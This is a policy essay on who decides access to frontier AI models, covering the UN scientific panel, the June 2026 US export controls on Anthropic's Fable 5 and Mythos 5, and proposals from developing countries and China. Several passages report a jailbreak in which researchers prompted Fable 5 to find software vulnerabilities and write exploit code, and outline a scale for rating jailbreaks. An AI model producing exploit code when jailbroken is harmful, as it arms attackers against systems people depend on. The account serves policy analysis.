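More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel. The General Assembly approved the appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese scientists and experts from Russia, Iran and Israel. Members serve in a personal capacity, so their agreement on a finding does not commit their governments to it. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa are the co-chairs.

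The Panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Governments could therefore read it before the first full meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN forum created by the same resolution. UN News (2026) described the Panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. The report represents a "broad consensus" among the Panel's members, who need not endorse every point.

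The Panel agrees with the International AI Safety Report on the basic trade-off in open weights. It says developers are best able to prevent misuse when a model is closed, though even then their control is insufficient, and that they can do almost nothing once the weights are public. The Panel gives more attention than the report to dependence on foreign suppliers. It counts as one advantage of open-weight models that the producer cannot revoke access, as customers of Fable 5 lost theirs in the June shutdown. The Panel also expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models. It suggests that help with computing power, regional development and language coverage would make other countries less dependent.

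The United Nations panel found that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded certain risk thresholds, but that they defined these thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or external verification. Laws require some disclosures, but government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Trusted evaluators would need much deeper access than they usually have to run some tests, such as checking a closed model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty.

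The Panel plans to update its findings during the year, with thematic briefs on new developments as they arise.

### Comparison with the UN climate panel

AFP described the new Panel as aiming to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for global warming. The IPCC has assessed climate research since 1988. Scientists write its reports, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Neither AI body works this way.

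| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Two UN bodies, 1988 |
| Role of governments in choosing people | 29 states nominated advisers | The General Assembly appoints all 40 members | Governments and other organisations nominate authors |
| Government approval of the text | None | None | Line by line for the summary |
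| Frequency | About once a year, with updates | Once a year, with briefs | A full assessment every five to seven years |
| Subject | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain | Climate science, impacts and responses |

When governments approve a summary line by line, it is harder for them to dismiss the findings afterwards, because their own delegates accepted the wording. But those delegates can also delay the summary or weaken its language. An AI assessment that took as long as the IPCC's would describe models that most people had stopped using.

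In the two AI bodies, governments are mainly involved in choosing the members, and the experts write the reports. This has let both bodies publish quickly once they were set up. The interim safety report appeared about six months after the Bletchley summit, and the UN Panel published its preliminary report within five months of its members taking office. Setting up the UN Panel took much longer. The preliminary report came 21 months after the Global Digital Compact, and most of that time was spent on diplomacy and recruitment.

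The UN Panel started more slowly, but it has a stronger claim to speak to all states. The General Assembly appointed it, whereas the British government's AI Security Institute provides part of the safety report's secretariat. A government with no adviser on the safety report could reasonably ask why it should accept the findings. That government had a vote on the UN Panel's membership, though not on the content of the Panel's report.

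The UN Panel's authority is not secure. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at the session that begins in September 2027. The resolution also asks the Secretary-General to support the Panel within existing resources and encourages voluntary donations.

For rules on access, speed seems to matter more than having governments formally approve every sentence. Governments can still endorse particular findings when they negotiate a rule, and would then need to agree only on the facts the rule depends on.

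### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they have good evidence may adopt rules that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm they wanted to prevent may already have happened.

The safety report gives an example of the first error. Some rules apply to a model only if its training used more than a certain amount of computing power. That threshold seemed a reasonable measure of ability while developers improved models mainly by using more computing power in training. They have since found ways to improve answers by using more computing power when a model responds, which the threshold does not count. A government that wrote the threshold into a treaty would find it difficult to change.

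Waiting for evidence is most dangerous with open weights, because the developer cannot recall the model if researchers discover a dangerous ability six months after release. Late evidence is much more useful for hosted models, because the developer can still restrict access.

A government that does not want any rule can also use the dilemma as an excuse, because it can always commission another study. According to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026), the preliminary report's main message is that the chance to agree common rules may not last. The Panel is more hopeful in its opening chapter and considers that chance still open, but its members clearly do not see their work as a reason to delay.

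Governments can reduce the dilemma by agreeing on conditional rules, which the safety report calls if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice build a weapon, then the developer must apply specified safeguards or restrict access. Negotiators can agree on the condition and the consequence before anyone knows which model will meet the condition. They then need evidence only to decide whether it has been met. Staged release also helps, because the developer can learn from a small group of users before taking a step it cannot reverse.

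Both methods depend on information that developers hold, because the evidence about a new model comes largely from the company's own tests, its internal records and the behaviour of its users. The two scientific bodies synthesise existing research and do not test models. Unless companies give independent evaluators access, the two bodies will often have to rely on what those companies publish.

It is difficult to put assessment before all rules on access, because governments need evidence to decide who should have access to a model, and someone outside the company needs access to produce that evidence. The most practical answer is to agree first on an exception for qualified evaluators. It involves far fewer people than public release, and other decisions depend on what the evaluators find. But evaluators can leak information or lose control of a model, so the exception would need its own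 security conditions.

### Do assessments arrive too late?

Critics can point out that a yearly report will always describe an older generation of AI. The 2026 safety report covers evidence published before December 2025, so its material was at least two months old on publication and is now a year old. It could not cover the Fable 5 shutdown in June 2026. The United Nations panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow about three- to eightfold in the year between two reports.

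The supporters' best reply is that some findings last much longer than others. Nobody expects next year's research to show that a developer can recall published weights or monitor how people use a model on their own computers. But figures such as benchmark scores and the gap between open and closed models need constant revision. A lasting rule on access should rest on the durable findings and leave the changing figures to a testing body that can update them.

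Updates and thematic briefs also help, but they cannot make either body quick enough to judge a particular release. If a company plans to launch a model next week, a government needs test results for that model, and AI safety institutes are better suited to provide them. The scientific bodies can assess whether the institutes' methods are reliable and what past results have shown.

### Two reports and one set of facts

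A government that dislikes the conclusions of one report could cite the other. The two bodies have tried to avoid this. The safety report narrowed its scope in 2026, partly to complement the UN Panel, which covers employment, human rights, culture and development as well as risks from advanced models. The two reports agree on the main facts about open weights but differ in emphasis.

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the bodies were fully independent. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, so a government that distrusted his judgement would have reason to doubt both reports. Two other members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, were also senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. Much of the research behind both reports comes from the same small group of laboratories and institutes. This overlap makes open contradiction unlikely,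 but it also means that a mistake in one report could be repeated in the other.

Two reports still seem better than one while neither has the support of every major power. China takes part in both. The United States nominated nobody to the latest safety report and voted against the UN appointments, so merging the two would not solve the more serious problem, which is the lack of US support. A merger would also put the safety report, the faster of the two, under a body whose terms the General Assembly can change.

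### When governments agree on the facts and still disagree

The most serious objection is that shared evidence does not settle a conflict of interest, and may even make it worse. If every government accepts that a new model is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, the developer's home government may decide to keep it from foreigners. Other governments may decide that their hospitals and banks urgently need it to repair their systems. All of them might have cared much less about who had access before the assessment.

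Climate policy is a cautionary example. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and states adopted the UN climate convention two years later, which suggests that a scientific report can help start negotiations. But decades of further assessments did not settle which countries should cut their emissions or who should pay.

Ministers at the Seoul summit wanted proposals on risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement did not mention thresholds. The first full edition of the safety report appeared less than two weeks before the Paris meeting, too late to influence much of the text, which diplomats had negotiated during January. But the interim report had been available since May 2024, and changed political priorities seem a likelier reason for the omission than a lack of evidence.

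Supporters can answer that agreed facts still limit each side's excuses. If evaluators show that a vetted hospital can use a model safely under supervision, a government that refuses access has to defend the refusal on other grounds, such as commercial advantage or distrust of the hospital's government. Evidence can also help negotiators find arrangements that serve both sides, such as giving foreign defenders a software repair tool instead of the full model. Negotiators would need to know what the restricted tool could do before they could design such an arrangement with much confidence.

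This reply justifies paying for the assessments and giving evaluators better access, but not postponing all negotiation until the scientists have finished. Some of the disputes are about who benefits and who decides, and governments could start negotiating those while the two bodies continue their work.

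## The case for leaving access to developers and their home governments

At present a developer usually decides who may use its new model, and its home government sometimes overrules it. Supporters of this arrangement would let international bodies discuss access in general but give them no say over a particular release.

Supporters of this approach can argue that developers understand their own models best. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic repeated their tests, ran the same tasks on other models and trained a new classifier to block the method, all in less than three weeks, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An international inspector would have had to ask the company for the data and staff to do the same work.

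A home government can also act within days. The US Commerce Department cut off foreign users three days after the launch, whereas the UN's scientific panel produced its first findings 21 months after the UN agreed on the panel. UN decisions are slow because they need consensus among states with competing interests, according to an opinion article in UN Today that otherwise argues for more public control of these models.

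Some of the information relevant to deciding who should have access is secret. An intelligence agency may know which foreign services are looking for a hacking tool, but it cannot share this with all 193 UN member governments without alerting those services. The US order against Fable 5 rested partly on the risk that the model would reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Both countries are permanent members of the UN Security Council and would expect a seat on any global body that decided who could use such a model.

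Finally, a national government answers to a legislature and courts. Six days after the June order, four members of Congress from both parties sent the Commerce Secretary twelve questions about it. By the end of the month, a customer had sued. A company or citizen harmed by an international body's decision might have no court to turn to.

### The American position

President Trump set out current US policy on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and promised an "America First cybersecurity effort" that would strengthen national security and "global AI dominance". He also wanted to protect American inventions from theft by adversaries. The order does not mention allies, the UN or any other international body.

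The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly treated export controls, protection of intellectual property and security screening as essential tools against foreign adversaries, according to the law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

The US has mostly taken the same position in its diplomacy. It refused to sign the Paris statement and voted against the appointments to the UN's scientific panel. It did sign the New Delhi declaration, but that text leaves the decisions to national governments.

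Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", with technical expertise and input from many interested groups. This is a good argument for national decisions for a country's own citizens, but people in other countries use the same models and have no vote in those institutions.

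### Project Glasswing

Anthropic voluntarily restricted access to a model before the government stepped in. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company considered a general release too risky. It instead offered the model to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers found them.

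According to UN Today, about 40 technology firms and other institutions received access at first, along with credits to pay for using the model. On 2 June Anthropic said it had added another 150 organisations. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that the roughly 200 firms in the programme that month included Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. Banks also took part.

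Anthropic admitted partners by invitation. The stated purpose was defensive cybersecurity, and the firms named make products that a large share of the world's computers depend on. This was a sensible basis for choosing the first partners, because repairing a widely used operating system also protects people who will never have access to Mythos. But it gave other organisations no criteria they could try to meet, and a hospital group or foreign bank that ran its own software could not apply, however carefully it would have used the model.

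The UN Today article objects that a private company made this choice without a government mandate or international oversight. Anthropic's defenders can reply that somebody had to choose quickly, and that the company gave up revenue by holding the model back. That restraint is some evidence of good faith, but it would not help an organisation that Anthropic had wrongly excluded.

### The June 2026 export controls

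In June the US government took over part of this choice. The table shows who could use the two models at each point.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June: launch | General public | Invited Glasswing partners |
| 12 June: first Commerce letter | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June: second letter | No customers | Organisations on a government list |
| 30 June: third letter | General public, from the next day | Selected US organisations, with talks continuing about the other partners |

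The dispute began with the Amazon report. Amazon's researchers had used specific prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon raised the matter with the government. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, according to the administration, Anthropic then failed to respond seriously.

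Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, and from then on the company needed a licence to provide either model to any country or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said that evening that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and it disabled both models for everybody.

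Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed organisations listed in an annex to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He explained that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's new classifier blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster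 warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

After the legal controls ended, Anthropic still did not treat the choice of partners as its own. It was working with the government on when the remaining Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, could have access to Mythos 5 again.

On 26 June, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners the government had approved. Officials had found that the model had abilities similar to those that had led to the Anthropic restrictions, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and released the model more widely on 9 July, in tiers with different restrictions. Axios reported that OpenAI had told the government such reviews were not sustainable.

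### Why using a model counted as an export

The government normally controls exports through published rules, in which the Commerce Department lists items and the destinations for which they require a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can act more quickly by sending an "is informed" letter to tell one company that particular transactions now need a licence.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic:

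- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- The Export Administration Regulations allow the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Under these rules, a company in California that shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office has made a "deemed export", even though the technology has not left the country. The order therefore covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned its clients that the order could also cover a customer whose internal software automatically sent requests to Fable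 5 on behalf of foreign employees.

The June letter was new in treating remote use of a model as a release of technology, and it applied to a model's outputs as well as its weights. If a programmer in Toronto sends code to Fable 5 and receives a list of the code's flaws, the weights never leave the provider's servers, and the programmer gets only text. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had taken the position that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. An earlier rule on AI exports, from January 2025, had applied to model weights, and the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it.

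Mayer Brown considered this use of the law novel. Congress was still working on a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests many legislators thought it lacked that power. The firm accepted that the danger from foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, but found no precedent for citing it to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

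Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to set the order aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal authority. The withdrawal of the order on 30 June ended the restriction but did not settle whether the government had the right to impose it.

### The voluntary testing framework

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a gentler procedure. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft had allowed 90 days, but industry representatives objected that this would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

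The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The government and the developer then choose together which trusted partners receive early access.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model. The June letter did not legally contradict this, because Lutnick relied on separate export legislation. But the framework is less voluntary than it looks, because developers now know that the government can use a compulsory power if voluntary cooperation fails.

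Officials went through the framework with companies at the White House on 4 August. They have not published it, and the main account of it comes from people who attended or were briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, only a limited number of employees could use the model, in a high-security environment with detailed logs.

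The framework excludes open models and rules out any reading that would restrict them after release. This is hard to defend on safety grounds, since open models, unlike closed ones, cannot be recalled. The administration may have feared that reviews would slow American open models while Chinese developers kept publishing theirs. That would be an industrial policy reason, and it does not protect other countries, which would receive an untested American open model on the day of its release.

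Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Secrecy about the classified test is easier to justify, since a developer or an attacker could use the questions to prepare. Publishing the general rules on who can qualify as a trusted partner would reveal much less. Yet it was unclear in August whether any foreign government could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The EU declined to comment, and the British government did not reply.

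The framework built on earlier arrangements: Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give a US standards agency access to major models before and after release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The government therefore has experience of this work. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme misses any major developer that declines to take part. It also warns that holding sensitive details of many models together in federal systems could attract attackers. Supporters of national control can use this warning to support their case, because an international body that held the same details would be an equally attractive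 target with more people inside it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
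- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

All of these companies except Nvidia had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Those commitments included outside evaluation only "as appropriate", so a standing promise of an external auditor is an improvement. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no auditor and that there is no single method of testing. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

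The four layers concern whether a company's controls work, not which users or countries should have a model or what notice a government should give before cutting them off. A company could follow the accord fully and still have to repeat the shutdown of June 2026.

### What allies lost, and the security reply

The June case is the best evidence both for and against this view. The government and the developer dealt with a suspected danger in 18 days, but organisations in allied countries lost two models overnight, one of which some of them had been using to defend their networks. Axios reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Allied governments received no warning, and the Commerce Department had not published any criteria they could have used to tell that a cut-off was likely or what would end it.

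Supporters of the decision have a serious argument for acting quickly. Officials who believe that attackers can exploit a flaw cannot give a week's notice, because the attackers would use that week. Officials also have to decide before they know everything, and suspending a hosted model unnecessarily is the less harmful mistake. They can restore the model, but they cannot undo an attack on a power grid, which would hurt allies too.

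This is a convincing defence of sudden action on 12 June if the danger was real, which Anthropic disputes. In its tests, weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every other model it tried could produce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, the suspension took a useful tool from defenders while attackers could get the same results elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, though it also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered both its old and new safeguards extremely strong. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether officials knew something the company did not.

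The security argument is much weaker for the two weeks that followed. The government could have warned allied ministries in confidence, as it does about other threats. When it restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations on 26 June, it could have included trusted defenders in allied countries. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. An allied electricity company that had used the model just as carefully had to wait, with no published rule to explain the delay.

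Officials could also have published criteria without revealing secrets. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could use an existing category for newly controlled items to publish the technical limits that concern it. Developers would then know in advance which abilities could lead to a licence requirement, and foreign customers could plan for one.

### Anthropic's proposal for a legal power to block releases

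Anthropic opposed the June order but agrees with the idea behind it, that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wants this done through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", with rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

Such a process needs some way to decide which jailbreaks are serious, and there was no agreed standard in June. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal would score a jailbreak on four points:

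1. how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
2. how many different kinds of attack it makes possible
3. how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
4. how easily someone could discover or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score very low on the first point because other models gave the same results. A government using this scale could reach a different score, but it would have to say which point it disputed. The companies that would have to obey the rules are writing the scale, so a government should check it before relying on it.

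The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick wanted many of the same things. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether it had held other developers to the same standard, and whether it had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether it had carried out the consultation and public notice that the law requires before the department identifies an emerging technology.

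None of their twelve questions was about allies. This lack of attention to allies is the main limit of the accountability that supporters of national control rely on. American legislators look after American companies and voters, so a fairer American procedure would help a user in Nairobi or Warsaw only when that user's interests matched those of American companies or voters. Congress could protect foreign interests in law, for instance by requiring confidential notice to allied governments or letting foreign hospitals and utilities apply for licences on published terms, but a later Congress could remove those protections without asking anyone abroad.

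A national power to suspend a hosted model in an emergency is therefore easier to justify than exclusive national control over who regains access. Responding to an emergency requires speed and secret intelligence, and the home government is better placed to provide both. After the first few days, it has time to consult the countries affected, and refusing to consult them gives them a strong reason to look for other suppliers.

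## The case for wider access, decided with every state present

Most of the countries that lost Fable 5 in June 2026 have no frontier developer and no say in who may use models built elsewhere. Supporters of wider access think international rules that only restrict models would make this inequality permanent. They want every state to help write the rules because all of them will be affected.

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN panel figures that Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) cite in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. If a treaty stopped developers from publishing the weights of powerful models, and limited hosted versions to partners that the developer's government approved, American hospitals would probably be among those partners. A hospital in Ghana could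 no longer download such models and would gain no right to use the hosted versions.

Ghana's government would then have little reason to enforce the treaty, for example by closing a local data centre that ran forbidden copies. States that benefit from an agreement are more likely to uphold it, so wider access could also make restrictions work better.

### What developing countries ask for

The Group of 77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, set out its position with China in July 2026. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and expected the next divide between countries to be about the capacity to develop, govern and adapt AI, more than about access to it. The Group made four requests:

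- permanent support for universities, regulators and research centres, including technology transfer, in place of isolated training courses
- voluntary financing for computing infrastructure, skills and institutions
- a UN forum that connects countries with partners and technical help
- closer coordination between UN bodies.

The Group accepted that AI should be safe and under human oversight, but wanted practical help so that all countries could apply these principles. It did not mention open-weight models or ask for a vote on who may use a particular model.

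The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, wanted more. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls for mandatory technology transfer and for treating national data as a sovereign resource. It also supports open-source AI because countries can adapt it to their own languages and avoid depending on one supplier.

The South Centre also wants developing countries to help set safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. This request affects access most directly, because those who write a safety test influence which models count as too dangerous to publish. For example, a test run only in English could pass a model whose safeguards fail in Swahili.

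Civil society groups from these countries have proposed a principle for dividing the work. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum asks states to recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities", an idea from climate agreements under which all states share a duty but richer ones do more. For access, this could mean that states with frontier developers pay for most of the testing and help other states check the results.

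### China's proposals

China presents itself as a partner for countries that fear exclusion. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as an "international public good" and the UN as the main channel for governing it. The plan proposes to help the Global South use AI, build open-source communities across borders, and create platforms on which countries recognise one another's safety assessments. Such recognition would let a small country rely on tests it could not afford to run.

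The plan supports safety guidelines for open-source communities and an open flow of only "non-sensitive" technology resources. It does not define "sensitive", so China could withhold a model on security grounds, as the United States did.

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). But three months earlier his government had used a security review to order Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from Beijing to Singapore, ORF Middle East reported.

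China published a second plan that month, with measures on data, computing power, open-source development and training, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Xi also offered developing countries a total of 5,000 training places over five years, or about 1,000 a year, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

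China's most ambitious proposal is a new body based in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

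WAICO is outside the UN system, even though China supports the UN as the main channel. Guterres nevertheless attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Experts at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western and few African participants. The criticism about Africa seems unfair, since The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counted ten African states among the founders. The criticism about commitments is stronger, because the aims that China's foreign ministry announced don't entitle members to use any particular model.

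The same experts suggested that Chinese companies had done more for other countries by publishing open models than the government had done through diplomacy. But they noticed that some Chinese developers, under commercial pressure, were moving towards staged releases. Countries can keep the models they have already downloaded but have no assurance of getting the next ones.

### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

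The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the UN forum where every state can discuss these questions. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025, in the same resolution as the scientific panel, to discuss international cooperation and help close digital divides. Two of its seven subjects directly concern access: how to help developing countries use AI applications and high-performance computing, and the development of open software, data and models. Like the panel, the Dialogue may not deal with military AI.

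The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. States do not negotiate a declaration at the session.

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, while *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the legal blog EJIL: Talk!, reports over 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. By either count, far more states took part than have endorsed any AI summit declaration. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

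The Co-Chairs found four areas of emerging agreement, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI can support development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity, "not access alone".
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, so they require investment and cooperation.
3. Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
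4. No single government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of the four settles the questions about access that the summit declarations left open.

The session also produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to link existing governance initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the idea and highlights Costa Rica's suggestion that countries agree on some technical basics by 2027, including shared terminology, comparable risk classifications and compatible incident reports. This is a modest aim, but a rule on access would need it, because two governments cannot apply the same restriction to "high-risk" models if they define the term differently.

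The Dialogue meets next in New York in May 2027. The Co-Chairs of that session must consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact. This will be states' first opportunity in the process to agree a text. The General Assembly may use the review to decide whether the Dialogue continues.

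### Why governments and other groups ranked priorities differently

Before the Geneva session, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and civil society. IT-Online reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. In more than 500 submissions, contributors asked for the process to continue.

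This ranking suggests that an agreement made up only of tests and restrictions would have trouble attracting most states, because they would take on duties without getting what they most want. It doesn't show that governments are indifferent to safety. A government can put capacity first and safety a close second, and the submissions came only from those who chose to write.

Negotiators could respond with a package deal. States without frontier developers could promise to report incidents, act against misuse on their territory and refuse to shelter companies that evade the rules. In return, they could receive computing time, help with testing, and fair terms for using hosted models. Each side has something the other wants, so a deal is possible even if they don't agree on which goal matters more.

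The risk is that governments will agree only on capacity building. They can pay for a training centre without deciding whether a dangerous model should be published, and without any major power giving up control of its companies. The New Delhi declaration, for example, promotes affordable AI but does not address testing before release. According to EJIL: Talk!, universal access is the theme most likely to produce commitments, because the participants' statements showed clear divisions on human rights and contained little on threats to peace and security.

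The different rankings also do not divide rich countries from poor ones. The Global South Alliance, another network of civil society groups, asked first for agreed "red lines" around unacceptable uses in its submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* includes a request to prohibit AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. A diplomat who treats safety as a concern only of wealthy states is therefore ignoring many people in developing countries who want limits as well as access.

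### Five ways to widen access

The proposals for wider access give countries different amounts of control.

| Route | What a country controls | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Use a foreign service | Which service it buys and for what | The provider and the provider's government |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Its own copy, and how it changes the model | The original developer for new versions, and often foreign chips or hosting |
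| Build a narrower system | The data, the design and the finished system | Computing power and skilled staff |
| Pool computing power with neighbours | A share of the facilities | Its partners, and usually foreign chips |
| Use money from a UN fund | How it spends the grant, within the fund's terms | Donors |

Foreign services are the quickest route to advanced AI, and American companies dominate them. American sites received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, and Chinese sites about 6%, according to RAND figures cited by Third World Network. Chinese models do better among software developers. ORF Middle East reported that their share of the text processed each week on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from under 2% in October 2024 to over 45% in data through April 2026.

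The UN's scientific panel considered several of these routes in its second thematic brief, published on 22 November 2026, a day before the special summit on AI safety in Barbados. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel found that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own. It advised them to start from the problem they want to solve. It also judged that the wider productivity gains from frontier models were still uncertain.

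In its advice on spending, the panel says that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value of any investment but currently attract the least money. A country that collects good recordings of a local language, for example, can use them again when a better model appears. A country can build a useful language model at modest cost from an open model, rented computing power and carefully selected local data.

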